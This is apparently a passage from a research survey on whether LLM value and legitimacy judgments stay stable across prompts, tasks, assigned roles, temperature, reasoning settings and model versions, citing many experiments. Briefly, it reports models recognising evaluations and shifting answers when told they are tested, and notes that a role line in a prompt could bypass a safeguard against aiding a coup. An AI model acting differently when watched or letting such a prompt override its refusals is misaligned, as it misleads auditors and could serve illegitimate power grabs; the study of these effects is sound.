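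The first of these matters most for cue weights, because the sentence both announces a test and names human values as the standard. Learning that someone is watching gives a head of state no new reason to care less about winning, but being expected to act on human values perhaps does. By the test for paraphrases, naming that standard arguably makes the prompt a new question. An experiment could separate the two effects by using "You are being tested" in one prompt and "Judge by human values" in another.

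The prompt without the sentence may also produce test effects. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models it examined internally distinguish evaluation from ordinary use. A list of five forecasts marked low or high, with a request for only a score, looks a lot like an experiment. Chupilkin may therefore have measured the difference between a test the model could detect and one the prompt announced. The difference between either of these and real use could be larger or smaller than that.

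Adding other sentences to a prompt can also remove a weight in some systems but not others. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had coding agents grade a file of written answers. One model had produced all the answers, but the labels attributed them to several. Every agent gave higher scores to answers labelled as the work of more capable models. An instruction to rate fairly removed the bias from Anthropic's Claude Code but not from OpenAI's Codex. Adding "be impartial" to a prompt about rival governments may therefore change the weight that some models give to signs of legitimacy.

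No one seems to have studied whether telling models they are being tested changes how they weigh the claims of rival governments. If it made them give less weight to pragmatic considerations here too, territorial control would probably lose the most. An audit that told models they were being tested would then overstate the weight they give constitutional procedure in ordinary use.

### The same choice inside different tasks

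People rarely ask a model only for a verdict; it usually comes up while the model is writing something else, such as an article or an essay. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* tests whether this larger task (the deployment context) changes what models choose. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, either with no task (the neutral condition) or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script. The prompt named the task in one line before the options and included an instruction after them to reason within that task. The model could write a few hundred words before it answered A or B. Results followed similar patterns in a version without the reasoning.

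The first half of the study used 15 countries and six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which of two countries has better vibes, and two had factual answers: which is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy. For each question, the researchers tested whether the model's choices differed between each pair of tasks by more than chance. They ran the same test for paraphrases and temperature with Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta.

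| What changed | Tests | Significant | Share | Expected by chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 60 | 22 | 37% | 3 |
| Paraphrase | 30 | 3 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Temperature | 150 | 8 | 5% | 7.5 |

The last column assumes the usual threshold, at which one test in twenty comes out significant when nothing has changed. By that standard, temperature had no visible effect. Paraphrases produced slightly more significant results than chance would predict, but if the tests are independent, chance alone would give three or more out of 30 about one time in five. Only the task had a clear effect. The shares measure how often a shift was detectable, not its size, and only one model went through all three comparisons.

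Across all five models, the share for task was also 37%, ranging from 25% for the small Llama-3.1-8B to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the six questions, the closest to an electoral mandate asks which of two countries is more democratic, and the answer should not depend on whether it appears in a school essay or on Reddit. Claude's choices on this question differed between tasks in eight of ten comparisons, while those of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3-30B differed in only one or two.

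Compared with its average across the five conditions, every model ranked countries of the Global South higher when writing a video script and lower when it had no task. The neutral prompt, which most studies use as their baseline, therefore also affects the rankings. The models' reasoning was most hedged under that prompt and read much like a school essay.

These judgments are about real countries, so a changed ranking doesn't show which facts gained or lost weight. The model may have valued the same facts differently or recalled different ones.

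### Coherent values and stable values

The other half of the study re-examines a well-known claim. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that large language models have coherent values of their own, and that coherence grows with the size of the model. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how much the model values it. In their formula, the probability of choosing outcome $x$ over outcome $y$ is

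$$\Phi(d), \quad \text{where } d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

Here $\mu$ is an outcome's average utility, $\sigma^2$ is how much that utility varies from one choice to the next, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the gap $d$ into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time, and as the gap widens, its choice becomes nearly certain.

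The formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular. The utilities also gave exchange rates, such as about ten American lives for one Japanese life in GPT-4o. Khan and colleagues later called this kind of result into question by including a neutral option.

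Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across seven languages, and also when they added typing errors, altered the punctuation, reworded the question or relabelled the options. The utilities also held when the question came after long stretches of software code. But the code was unrelated to the choice, so this tested the effect of distraction rather than the effect of the task.

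Another experiment in the same paper shows how far a role can change the results. To place politicians on a political map, the researchers had Llama-3.3-70B choose between outcomes after a line such as "You are Joe Biden". The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. A good imitation should produce this difference, and the researchers didn't present it as a weakness. But it shows that a model's preferences can be coherent under each prompt and still change from one prompt to another.

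*LLMs Contain Multitudes* applied the same kind of formula to 50 outcomes in each of its five conditions. The overall order was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between conditions. This supports part of the original claim, but the correlation is high partly because the list includes outcomes as different as nuclear war and receiving one dollar, which almost any sensible prompt would put in the same order. The order was less stable within narrower groups. For outcomes about human life in different regions, Qwen's rankings in its two most different conditions correlated at only 0.42. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two conditions.

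Exchange rates were much less stable. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided one utility by the other in each of the five conditions. For the median pair, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest. Between any two conditions, the ratios typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Some of the 2.47 must be sampling error, since the largest of five noisy estimates would exceed the smallest even if the true ratios were identical. Ratios also become extreme when the denominator is close to zero. Still, even the ranking of serious outcomes changed between conditions. Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a video script, and for none in the other conditions.

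Of the four stability tests, the weights pass the one for ranking, since their broad order holds, but fail the one for ratios, since the exchange rates change. Which result carries over to political legitimacy depends on how far apart the cues' weights are. If a model gives far more weight to constitutional procedure than to foreign recognition, that order will probably survive a change of task. The weights for procedure and mandate are probably closer. If procedure counts 1.5 times as much as mandate, a shift in that ratio by a factor of 1.55 is just enough to put mandate ahead.

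Two other papers tested the coherence claim. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They rewrote 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' statements in seven versions, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. For three sizes of GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning, the share of cases in which a better version never did worse ranged from 25% to 74%. This standard is strict, because each version faced each alternative 20 times and one changed answer could be enough for a failure. But an experimenter who switches a mandate from absent to present makes a similar assumption, that a landslide would help a claimant at least as much as a narrow win. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that none of six models gave numerical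 valuations that could all have come from a single utility.

The second test is whether the utilities predict how much effort a model makes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced the coherent choices in seven models, with formulas that predicted 94% of new choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and promised that a winning entry would bring about an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. If the utilities worked as incentives, the high-ranked outcomes should have produced better writing. Judges who didn't know which outcome had been promised preferred those texts 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Texts written after a plain appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of their comparisons. By analogy, the weights in a model's verdicts on two governments may be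 a poor guide to how well it drafts a decree for either of them.

### Judges, soldiers, diplomats and citizens

A task can imply a role, as a school essay implies a pupil writing it, but a prompt can also assign one directly. No published experiment seems to have asked models to assess rival governments as a judge, a soldier, a diplomat and a citizen in turn, but two experiments on other political questions are fairly similar.

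In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places the respondent on a map with an economic and a social axis. Before the test, the prompt used answers to a moral questionnaire to describe someone who either endorsed or rejected a moral value. In one version, this was the model itself. In another, it was a person whose answers the model had to predict. In a third, it was a voter, and the model played a political strategist choosing the answers most likely to appeal to them. The table shows the average distance the models moved on the map between rejecting a value and endorsing it, which works like a cue weight for that value.

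| Moral value | Model's own value | Predicting a person | Strategist courting a voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 8.62 | 8.65 | 11.65 |
| Care | 7.92 | 8.59 | 10.96 |
| Authority | 7.61 | 8.55 | 10.15 |
| Loyalty | 6.16 | 7.28 | 9.04 |
| Purity | 5.52 | 5.99 | 7.39 |
| Utilitarianism (the greatest overall benefit) | 3.67 | 5.37 | 6.08 |
| Deontology (duties and rules) | 3.07 | 2.60 | 4.56 |

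The strategist's figures are between 1.3 and 1.7 times those in the first column, and the order of the seven values is the same in all three columns. On average, the role made the weights larger without changing their ranking. Roles may still change the ranking in individual models, since an average over 12 models can hide such changes. The order also changed when the prompt left out the questionnaire answers and just said that the model strongly endorsed or rejected the value. Authority then had the largest effect, and fairness dropped to fourth.

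The larger shifts in the strategist's role make sense, because someone who wants to win over a voter has good reason to go further in the voter's direction than the voter's own answers would. But the three versions also ask for different things (an opinion, a prediction and a sales pitch), so the figures don't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the question.

In the second experiment, from *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), four models voted on someone else's behalf. Each received short biographies of 100 invented Americans and a list of policies. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes and a no would be for that person over time, and a formula turned the estimates into a vote.

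Given the same biography and policy, models often voted differently as trustees than as delegates. Support for more immigration averaged 59% in the delegates' votes and 92% in the trustees', when the formula gave most weight to the long term. On contested policies, the trustees' votes were closer to the position the model took without a biography. Agreement with that position rose from 63% for delegates to 83% for trustees in GPT-4o, and from 57% to 72% in Claude Sonnet. On subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, the trustees' votes moved towards the experts' view, which the models already shared.

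### Is a shift between roles a defect?

One argument that such shifts are proper is that people in different offices have different duties. Fulay and colleagues cite Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who sacrifices his judgment to their opinion betrays them. Under the delegate theory, a representative fails voters by ignoring their opinion. A model that voted identically in both roles would be performing at least one of them incorrectly.

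When rival governments claim the same country, the weight given to control and procedure should depend on the role. Taft looked mainly at control because he had to decide whether Tinoco's regime could bind Costa Rica. The American government had to decide whether to reward a coup, so it looked at procedure. A soldier who has sworn to defend the constitution has a reason to put procedure first, but a diplomat who needs to evacuate her citizens through the airport has to deal with whoever holds it. If a model used the same weights in all these roles, that would suggest it had ignored the role.

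But a role may also change the weights for reasons unrelated to duty. A model playing a soldier could imitate soldiers in films and defer to force more than real military law allows. Fulay and colleagues' results also show that a role can increase the influence of the model's own leanings. A trustee has more discretion than a delegate, and on contested policies the models used it to favour their default positions. The votes alone don't show whether a shift reflects good judgment or bias, since the models moved towards their defaults on both sets of policies.

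Assigned roles could also create a security problem, because anyone can write one into a prompt. Someone planning a coup can write "You are legal adviser to the provisional military council" as easily as a judge can describe her court. If that line greatly reduces the weight a model gives to constitutional procedure, a safeguard based on procedure fails exactly when it is needed. Anthropic's request that Claude refuse to be one of the "many hands" of an illegitimate power grab would mean little if a job title in the prompt could change whether Claude refuses.

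Both sides are partly right, depending largely on the question. A role can change what someone ought to do, but not who controls the capital, and it should make little difference to whether a claimant broke the constitution. "Is she the rightful government?" falls in between, because a judge may hear it as a question of law and a citizen as a question of consent. Experimenters can find out which answers a role changes by asking about the facts, rightfulness and action in every role. They can then distinguish a soldier who obeys a junta while calling it unlawful from one who now thinks it is lawful.

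The prompt must also make the judge's duty clear. "You are a judge" could describe an international arbitrator, who may treat control as decisive, or a member of a constitutional court, who usually gives that weight to procedure. If the prompt doesn't specify which, a shift in the weights may reflect how the model interpreted the role.

Some changes of role don't change the duty, so they make good controls. Zhou and Ackerman ended their writing prompts with either "You are a world-class" essayist or "You are a skilled" one, and judges preferred the world-class version in 61.2% of comparisons across four kinds of text. It is reasonable for this wording to improve an essay, but a "world-class judge" and a "skilled judge" should give the cues the same weights. If the weights differ as much between those two as between a judge and a soldier, the difference in duty probably isn't the cause.

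Leaving the role out isn't a neutral control. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models scored the people in moral dilemmas with and without an assigned persona. GPT-4o gave higher scores without a persona than with any of the personas tested, whereas Llama 4 Maverick and a large Qwen model gave lower ones. An experimenter who compared only a "judge" prompt with a no-role prompt could therefore mistake the effect of having any role for the effect of being a judge.

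A role also brings associations that the experimenter didn't intend. Changing one attribute of a persona can change others that the experiment was supposed to hold fixed, mixing their effects (*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, 2026). "Soldier" may suggest a young man with conservative views, and "diplomat" someone from a rich country. One remedy is to give every role the same stated age, sex and nationality, and to state that none belongs to a political party.

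It also matters whether the prompt gives the role to the model ("You are a soldier") or to the user ("I am a soldier"). *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) varies the user's stated identity, the user's stated opinion and the model's persona separately. The user's identity can have an effect of its own, as PowerBench found with requesters who claimed to be AI agents. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026), two small models rated how wrong various acts were after a conversation that implied one of 20 professions for the user, and the ratings varied with the profession. The models' duties had not changed, so the shift is hard to defend as anything more than a guess at what the user wanted to hear.

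A model's role may also affect whether it suspects a test. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), researchers had a model respond to a series of scenarios as several characters. The character described as wary of exploitation was the most vocal about being tested, and asked whether the evaluator was cataloguing its ethics. This is only a hint, because the researchers ran each item once per character, in one long conversation. But if a "judge" suspects a test more often than a "citizen" does, some of the difference between their weights could come from Chupilkin's effect.

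Writing down the expected shifts first is the best protection against explaining every result after the fact. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* did this for its three kinds of traveller, naming in advance three attributes whose weights should depend on the customer. For rival governments, the researcher might predict that procedure will count for more with a constitutional judge than with a diplomat, and control for less. A shift that matches the prediction is evidence that the model has understood the office. If the weight on recognition doubles for the judge, whose constitution doesn't mention it, that counts against the model.

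## Do temperature and reasoning settings change the weights?

Two experimenters can send a model the same prompt and get different weights if they use different temperature or reasoning settings. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. A reasoning setting controls whether the model works through the question in writing before it answers, and roughly how much it may write. Temperature should affect the weights mainly by rescaling the probabilities of possible words, whereas reasoning could also improve the model's judgment.

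### How temperature acts on a one-word answer

A language model gives every possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If $u_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, the probability of that word is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that economists use the same formula for people who pick the option worth most to them after some random noise. Temperature sets the size of the noise. If the answer is one word and only A and B are possible, the formula reduces to

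$$P_\tau(A) = \frac{p^{1/\tau}}{p^{1/\tau} + (1-p)^{1/\tau}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of A at temperature 1. Suppose a model gives claimant A a probability of 0.60 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the probability is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. At temperature 0 the software simply takes the word with the highest score, and the model picks A every time.

Changing the temperature can change a forced-choice weight without changing how the model orders the claimants. In the earlier two-cue example, procedure is worth 30 points and mandate 20, and at temperature 1 the model has a 73% chance of picking a claimant who leads by 20 points.

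| Temperature | Weight of procedure | Weight of mandate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 1.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 1.81 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

In every row, the claimant with both cues ranks first, followed by those with procedure alone, mandate alone and neither. The weights change between rows, and near temperature 0 their ratio changes too. The ratio is distorted more when the cues have similar weights. For example, if procedure were worth 21 points, its weight would be nearly equal to mandate's at temperature 1 but still twice as large at temperature 0.

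On a rating scale, a low temperature can hide a weak cue. Suppose a model rates an unrecognised claimant 50 with probability 0.8 and 60 with probability 0.2, and recognition changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. At temperature 1, recognition raises the average rating from 52 to 54. At temperature 0, the model answers 50 in both cases, so the measured weight of recognition is zero. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) notes the same effect in survey answers, where temperature changes the average response as well as the spread. Lower temperatures also made the simulated answers less like those of real people.

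### Why the formula fails when the model reasons first

A model that reasons before it answers makes hundreds of random choices, and temperature affects all of them. Its reasoning may settle the answer before it reaches the final word. In that case, the 60% is how often the reasoning leads to A, and the two-option formula no longer applies.

Lowering the temperature can even shift the choice in the opposite direction from the one the formula predicts. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model's reasoning begins with the constitution in 40% of runs, with the election in 30%, and with control of the territory in 30%. The first opening always leads to A and the other two always lead to B, so the model picks A in 40% of runs. The formula would predict that this share falls to 31% at temperature 0.5 and to 0% at temperature 0. Instead, it rises to 47% and then to 100%, because the constitution is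 the most likely opening and lowering the temperature makes it more common.

### What the temperature checks found

In the most direct test of weights, the hotel audit repeated 594 of its choice sets at temperature 0, and the weights relative to price were stable. A top guest rating counted 1.07 times as much as a high price at temperature 0.7 and 1.06 times as much at 0. The eco-certificate counted 0.39 times as much as a high price at both temperatures.

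For most of the models, though, the check could hardly have come out differently. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* also put 108 choice sets to eleven of its models five times each at temperature 0.7, and eight of the eleven gave the same answer every time. Lowering the temperature makes answers vary less, so it can change little if they hardly vary at 0.7. The audit also set top-p to 0.9, which keeps only the likeliest words that together make up 90% of the probability, so an answer with a probability above 0.9 was already certain to be chosen.

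*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, the study of willingness to pay for hotel rooms, found that estimates at temperature 0 were generally representative of ten runs at 0.7, but that the spread between runs depended heavily on the model. In the deployment-context study, changing the temperature produced no more significant differences than chance would. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), which had models imitate survey respondents, found very similar averages and spreads at three temperatures.

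Huang and colleagues gave their everyday dilemmas to four models at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1, and compared how often the models chose each of the ten values. The chi-squared statistics, which measure the difference between the three distributions, ranged from 1.1 to 5.9, far below the 28.9 needed for significance. They are also well below 18, the average expected by chance if the three sets of answers were independent, probably because the models mostly gave the same answers to the same questions, which the test doesn't account for. The result suggests that temperature has little effect on how often the models choose each value, but the study didn't measure cue weights.

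Wu and Xiao (2026) did find a difference in one check in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*. They had models choose which of two simulated patients to treat first. Some fields in the descriptions tended to differ between two hidden groups of patients, as a neighbourhood or an occupation might. Wu and Xiao measured the weight of these fields as the change in a patient's chance of being chosen when the fields switched to the values that patient would have in the other group. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, they estimated the weight from one answer per prompt at temperature 0 and from twenty answers per prompt at temperature 1.

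| What the fields predict about risk | Weight at temperature 0 | Weight at temperature 1 | Weight the examples support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.7 | 16.7 | 0 |
| A good deal | 22.2 | 16.3 | 23.2 |

The last column comes from a statistical model fitted to the same 80 example patients that the language model saw. Wu and Xiao's main conclusion holds because the language model gives useless fields far too much weight at both temperatures. When the fields are informative, the weight looks about right at temperature 0 but too low at temperature 1, where its 95% interval is 13.0 to 19.6.

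Wu and Xiao caution that they changed the number of answers along with the temperature. More answers should make an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it, so temperature is the more likely cause. The change was also in the expected direction, because lowering the temperature usually increases a forced-choice weight. But this comparison covers only one model in two conditions.

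### Why temperature 0 doesn't show that a weight is robust

At temperature 0 a model tends to repeat its answer, which is easy to mistake for stability. Lowering the temperature reduces random variation but can make the answer depend more on the wording. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model picks claimant A over claimant B with probability 0.60 under one wording and 0.40 under a paraphrase. The two wordings look similar, and two runs of the same wording disagree 48% of the time. At temperature 0, the model always picks A under the first wording and B under the second.

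Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, found this in real models. They asked models which of two answers to a task was better, using 40 pairs of answers, 48 wordings of the instructions and both orders of the answers, with four calls for each combination. They split the disagreement between verdicts on the same pair into parts due to the wording, the order, the interaction between the two, and randomness between repeated calls. The table shows three of these parts for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Each figure is that part's contribution to the probability that two randomly chosen verdicts on the same pair differ.

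| Source of disagreement | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Another call with the same prompt | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.011 | 0.054 |
| Order of the options | 0.055 | 0.178 |

Disagreement between repeated calls almost vanished, while dependence on the wording rose nearly fivefold. Google's Gemma4-31B-IT showed a smaller effect in the same direction. The effect held for both models on 320 new items and with 24 new wordings.

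Qwen depended more on wording at temperature 0 than at temperature 1, but the difference appears only after correcting for chance. With only four calls per combination, chance alone makes two equivalent wordings look different. Feng and colleagues removed this error by measuring agreement only between separate calls. Without the correction, Qwen's dependence on wording was 0.055 at both temperatures, because the chance differences at temperature 1 happened to be as large as the real increase at temperature 0.

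Answer order also matters when measuring cue weights. When Feng and colleagues took four votes on each pair, two in each order, exact ties rose from 19% at temperature 1 to 39% at temperature 0. In nearly all of Qwen's ties at temperature 0, all four votes went to whichever answer came first. This pattern, called position lock, can make cues of different weight look equal.

An experimenter who runs each of the sixteen legitimacy profiles ten times at temperature 0 may get ten identical answers for each profile and a standard error of zero. That standard error doesn't measure how much the answers would change if the prompt were paraphrased, so the experimenter needs to divide the calls between different wordings and repeats of the same wording.

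A model can respond differently to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Wu and Xiao sent Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same prompts at that setting in August and October 2026, and it made the same choice in only 80.5% of cases. GPT-5.6 Terra doesn't accept a temperature, so it ran at its default setting. In two October runs, it matched its August choices in 82% and 83% of cases.

### Turning reasoning on

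Reasoning can make answers both less repeatable and more accurate. When Feng and colleagues let Gemma reason for up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), disagreement between repeated calls rose from 0.013 to 0.093, but Gemma's average verdicts moved closer to the correct ones. Researchers asking models about rival governments have no correct answers to compare against, so they could measure the added variation but couldn't tell whether the judgments had improved.

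The clearest evidence on moral judgments comes from *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026). Madur gave five models 100 scenarios, three times each, with reasoning on and off. The scenarios included trolley problems and policy disputes such as predictive policing. The models also named the ethical theory behind each verdict.

| Model | Verdicts that changed | Named theories that changed | Average reasoning tokens |
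|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Some of these changes are probably chance, because verdicts also varied between the three runs of the same setting in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. The last column shows that the amount of reasoning with "reasoning on" varied widely between models. Claude wrote about one sentence of reasoning, so its 1% is weak evidence of what long reasoning would do. Gemini's "off" setting still allowed minimal reasoning.

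The five models disagreed on 21 scenarios before reasoning. When they reasoned, the average number of model pairs that agreed on those scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Madur warns that this result isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Selection may also explain part of the rise, because scenarios picked for disagreement would probably show somewhat less of it on any second run.

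Ten sets of scenarios in Madur's study come closer to measuring weights. Each set told the same story three times with a different nationality, religion or other personal detail. DeepSeek's verdict depended on that detail in three sets without reasoning and in one set with it. For GPT-5.5, the number fell from two sets to one. If this held in a larger sample, reasoning would be reducing the weight models give to facts that shouldn't matter. It might then also reduce the weight they give to the name of the foreign power that recognises a government.

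No study seems to have tested whether longer reasoning changes the weights of political facts. Asking for a written reason is a rough substitute, and its effects differ by subject. In the hotel audit, asking for the reason before the choice moved no weight by more than 0.8 points, but in Chupilkin's endorsement experiment, asking for a justification sharply raised DeepSeek's penalties for Chinese and Russian backing. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) has a suitable design for testing longer reasoning, since it estimates AMCEs for nine attributes of people in a traffic dilemma and includes models with reasoning both on and off. However, its overall score measures how far a model's weights are from the human average, and two very different sets of weights can be equally far from that average.

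A test of reasoning length should also record how much each model wrote. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that raising the effort setting barely lengthened the reasoning on arithmetic and lengthened it only modestly on other tasks, so the setting worked more like an upper limit on length.

### Settings the experimenter cannot change

Several recent models accept only one temperature. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra rejected any other value in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), so that study could vary temperature and response format independently in only three of its five models. Researchers can't always see whether a model used the temperature they requested. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* requested 0.5 for every model through an intermediary service that doesn't report the temperature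 applied. Two of its OpenAI models accept only 1.0, and the documentation for Kimi K2.5 lists its temperature as fixed.

Reasoning has similar limits. It can't be switched off in two of the models tested in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of cognitive biases: DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model. Changing one setting can also force a change in the other. In *HireWatch* (2026), a study of hiring decisions, turning on reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also moved the temperature from 0 to 1, because Anthropic's interface didn't allow temperature 0 with extended reasoning at the time. The effects of the two changes therefore can't be separated. A fair comparison would also run the model without reasoning at temperature 1.

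Even when a model accepts a high temperature, its answers can become unusable. Hung and colleagues planned to run their conjoint studies at a temperature of 1.5, but dropped the test after a trial with GPT-4o produced incoherent explanations and some answers that were hundreds of lines long.

When experimenters can't change the temperature, they can still repeat each prompt at the default setting and estimate how often the model gives each answer. One run is not enough, because the weights can vary between runs. In Wu and Xiao's three runs of the same prompts, GPT-5.6 Terra's weight for the uninformative fields was 29.3, 19.7 and 22.7 points.

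## Do the weights carry over from one model version to the next?

A cue weight measured on last year's model may not describe this year's, because retraining can change how a model uses the same facts. To measure that change, an experimenter has to give both versions the same prompts under the same settings. The series of conjoint experiments closest to this subject, on decisions to go to war, changed the prompts and the models at the same time.

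### The 2025 war experiment

A year before the study with the test sentence, Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, told GPT-4o-mini that it led a nuclear-armed country and asked whether it would order an invasion within a month, from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely). The five scenarios were a pre-emptive war over suspected weapons of mass destruction, a humanitarian intervention, a war over a sphere of influence, an attack on a self-governing island, and the defence of such an island against a neighbour. Each scenario came with seven forecasts, each set to one of two levels, which made 128 profiles. He ran every profile 100 times in each scenario, for a total of 64,000 answers.

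Two of the seven attributes resemble legitimacy cues. Domestic support (65% or 25%) is a little like an electoral mandate, though it concerns support for a war rather than a government. International condemnation (universal or limited) is roughly the opposite of foreign recognition.

| Attribute | Average weight | Range over the five scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| High domestic support | +25.6 | +23.1 to +29.6 |
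| High probability of victory | +22.9 | +20.0 to +24.9 |
| Universal condemnation | −8.9 | −6.9 to −10.5 |
| High military casualties | −7.6 | −5.0 to −10.8 |
| Severe economic shock | −6.5 | −5.2 to −8.3 |
| High civilian casualties | −5.7 | −3.9 to −8.6 |
| Closing window of opportunity | +1.1 | −1.2 to +2.8 |

Only the smallest weight changed sign between scenarios. Domestic support had the largest weight in all five, though its lead over victory in the pre-emptive war was only 0.4 points, which could be chance. The ranking of the four drawbacks varied more. Condemnation weighed the most of the four in three scenarios and the least in the defence of the island. Domestic support counted 2.2 times as much as condemnation when the model was attacking the island and 4.3 times as much when it was defending it. This variation isn't necessarily a fault, since the weights may reasonably differ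 between wars.

The weights on condemnation and domestic support also depended strongly on whether victory was likely. Condemnation subtracted 13.7 points when victory was likely and 4.2 when it was unlikely. Domestic support added 33.7 points when victory was likely and 17.5 when it was unlikely. An experiment with a larger share of wars unlikely to be won would therefore have produced smaller average weights for both.

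### Five models, one scenario

Chupilkin then gave the sphere-of-influence scenario to four other models.

| Model | Mean score | Domestic support | Victory | Condemnation | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 | +26.4 | +24.9 | −8.5 | domestic support |
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | +1.0 | +1.6 | −2.3 | condemnation |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 26.5 | +6.2 | +3.9 | −9.6 | condemnation |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1 | +18.7 | −7.7 | −7.6 | closing window (+19.3) |
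| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.6 | +13.5 | +9.4 | −6.6 | domestic support |

He calls the results remarkably consistent across models. That is fair for the direction of the two cue-like attributes' effects, because all five models counted domestic support in favour of war and condemnation against it. But the ranking of the attributes varied. Domestic support had the largest weight in only two of the five models, and condemnation had the largest in two others.

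Claude 3.5 Sonnet was *less* willing to invade when victory was likely. Chupilkin suspects the model struggled with the scenario. GPT-4o's weights are small because it answered close to zero almost every time, so they are weak evidence of its priorities.

These models are from the 2024 generation, and their makers have replaced them several times since. The numbers are out of date, but they still show how much models of about the same age can differ under one prompt.

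### From domestic support to success

A later version of the paper, *The Prompt War* (2025), uses a newer panel of six models and a redesigned prompt. The four models from Anthropic and Google gave the most weight to domestic support, while the two from OpenAI gave the most weight to victory. In Chupilkin's 2026 study, by contrast, most models gave the most weight to success without the test sentence, and none gave the most weight to domestic support.

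The three designs differ in too many ways to conclude that newer models give less weight to public opinion and more to winning.

| | First version, 2025 | Later version, 2025 | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 5, four of them in one scenario only | 6 | 20 |
| Attributes | 7, mostly with figures | 7, high or low | 5, high or low |
| Foreign reaction | condemnation | sanctions | none |
| Civilian deaths | in the invaded country | separately for each country | country not stated |
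| Situation | five detailed scenarios | none in the main test | one sentence on the war's aim |
| Runs per profile | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Weight of victory divided by weight of domestic support | 0.89 (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.89 | 1.9 |

The last row isn't strictly comparable either, because the 2026 figure comes from standardised scores. Raw scores give more influence to models that use a wide range of the scale.

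Results for two models show how much the study design alone could matter. Gemini 2.0 Flash was tested in both versions of the 2025 paper, and its weight on victory rose from 9.4 points to 20.7 and its weight on domestic support from 13.5 to 22.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in the later 2025 panel and the 2026 one. In 2025 it gave domestic support 1.1 points more weight than victory, and in 2026 it gave the most weight to something else. Both models kept the same name, so unless Google or Anthropic changed them without saying so, the new prompts moved the weights.

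It is harder to say which part of the design was responsible. Dropping the figures is a plausible cause, since a model told only that the chance of success is "low" may treat defeat as nearly certain. But the later 2025 version had also dropped the figures, and domestic support still came first in four of its six models.

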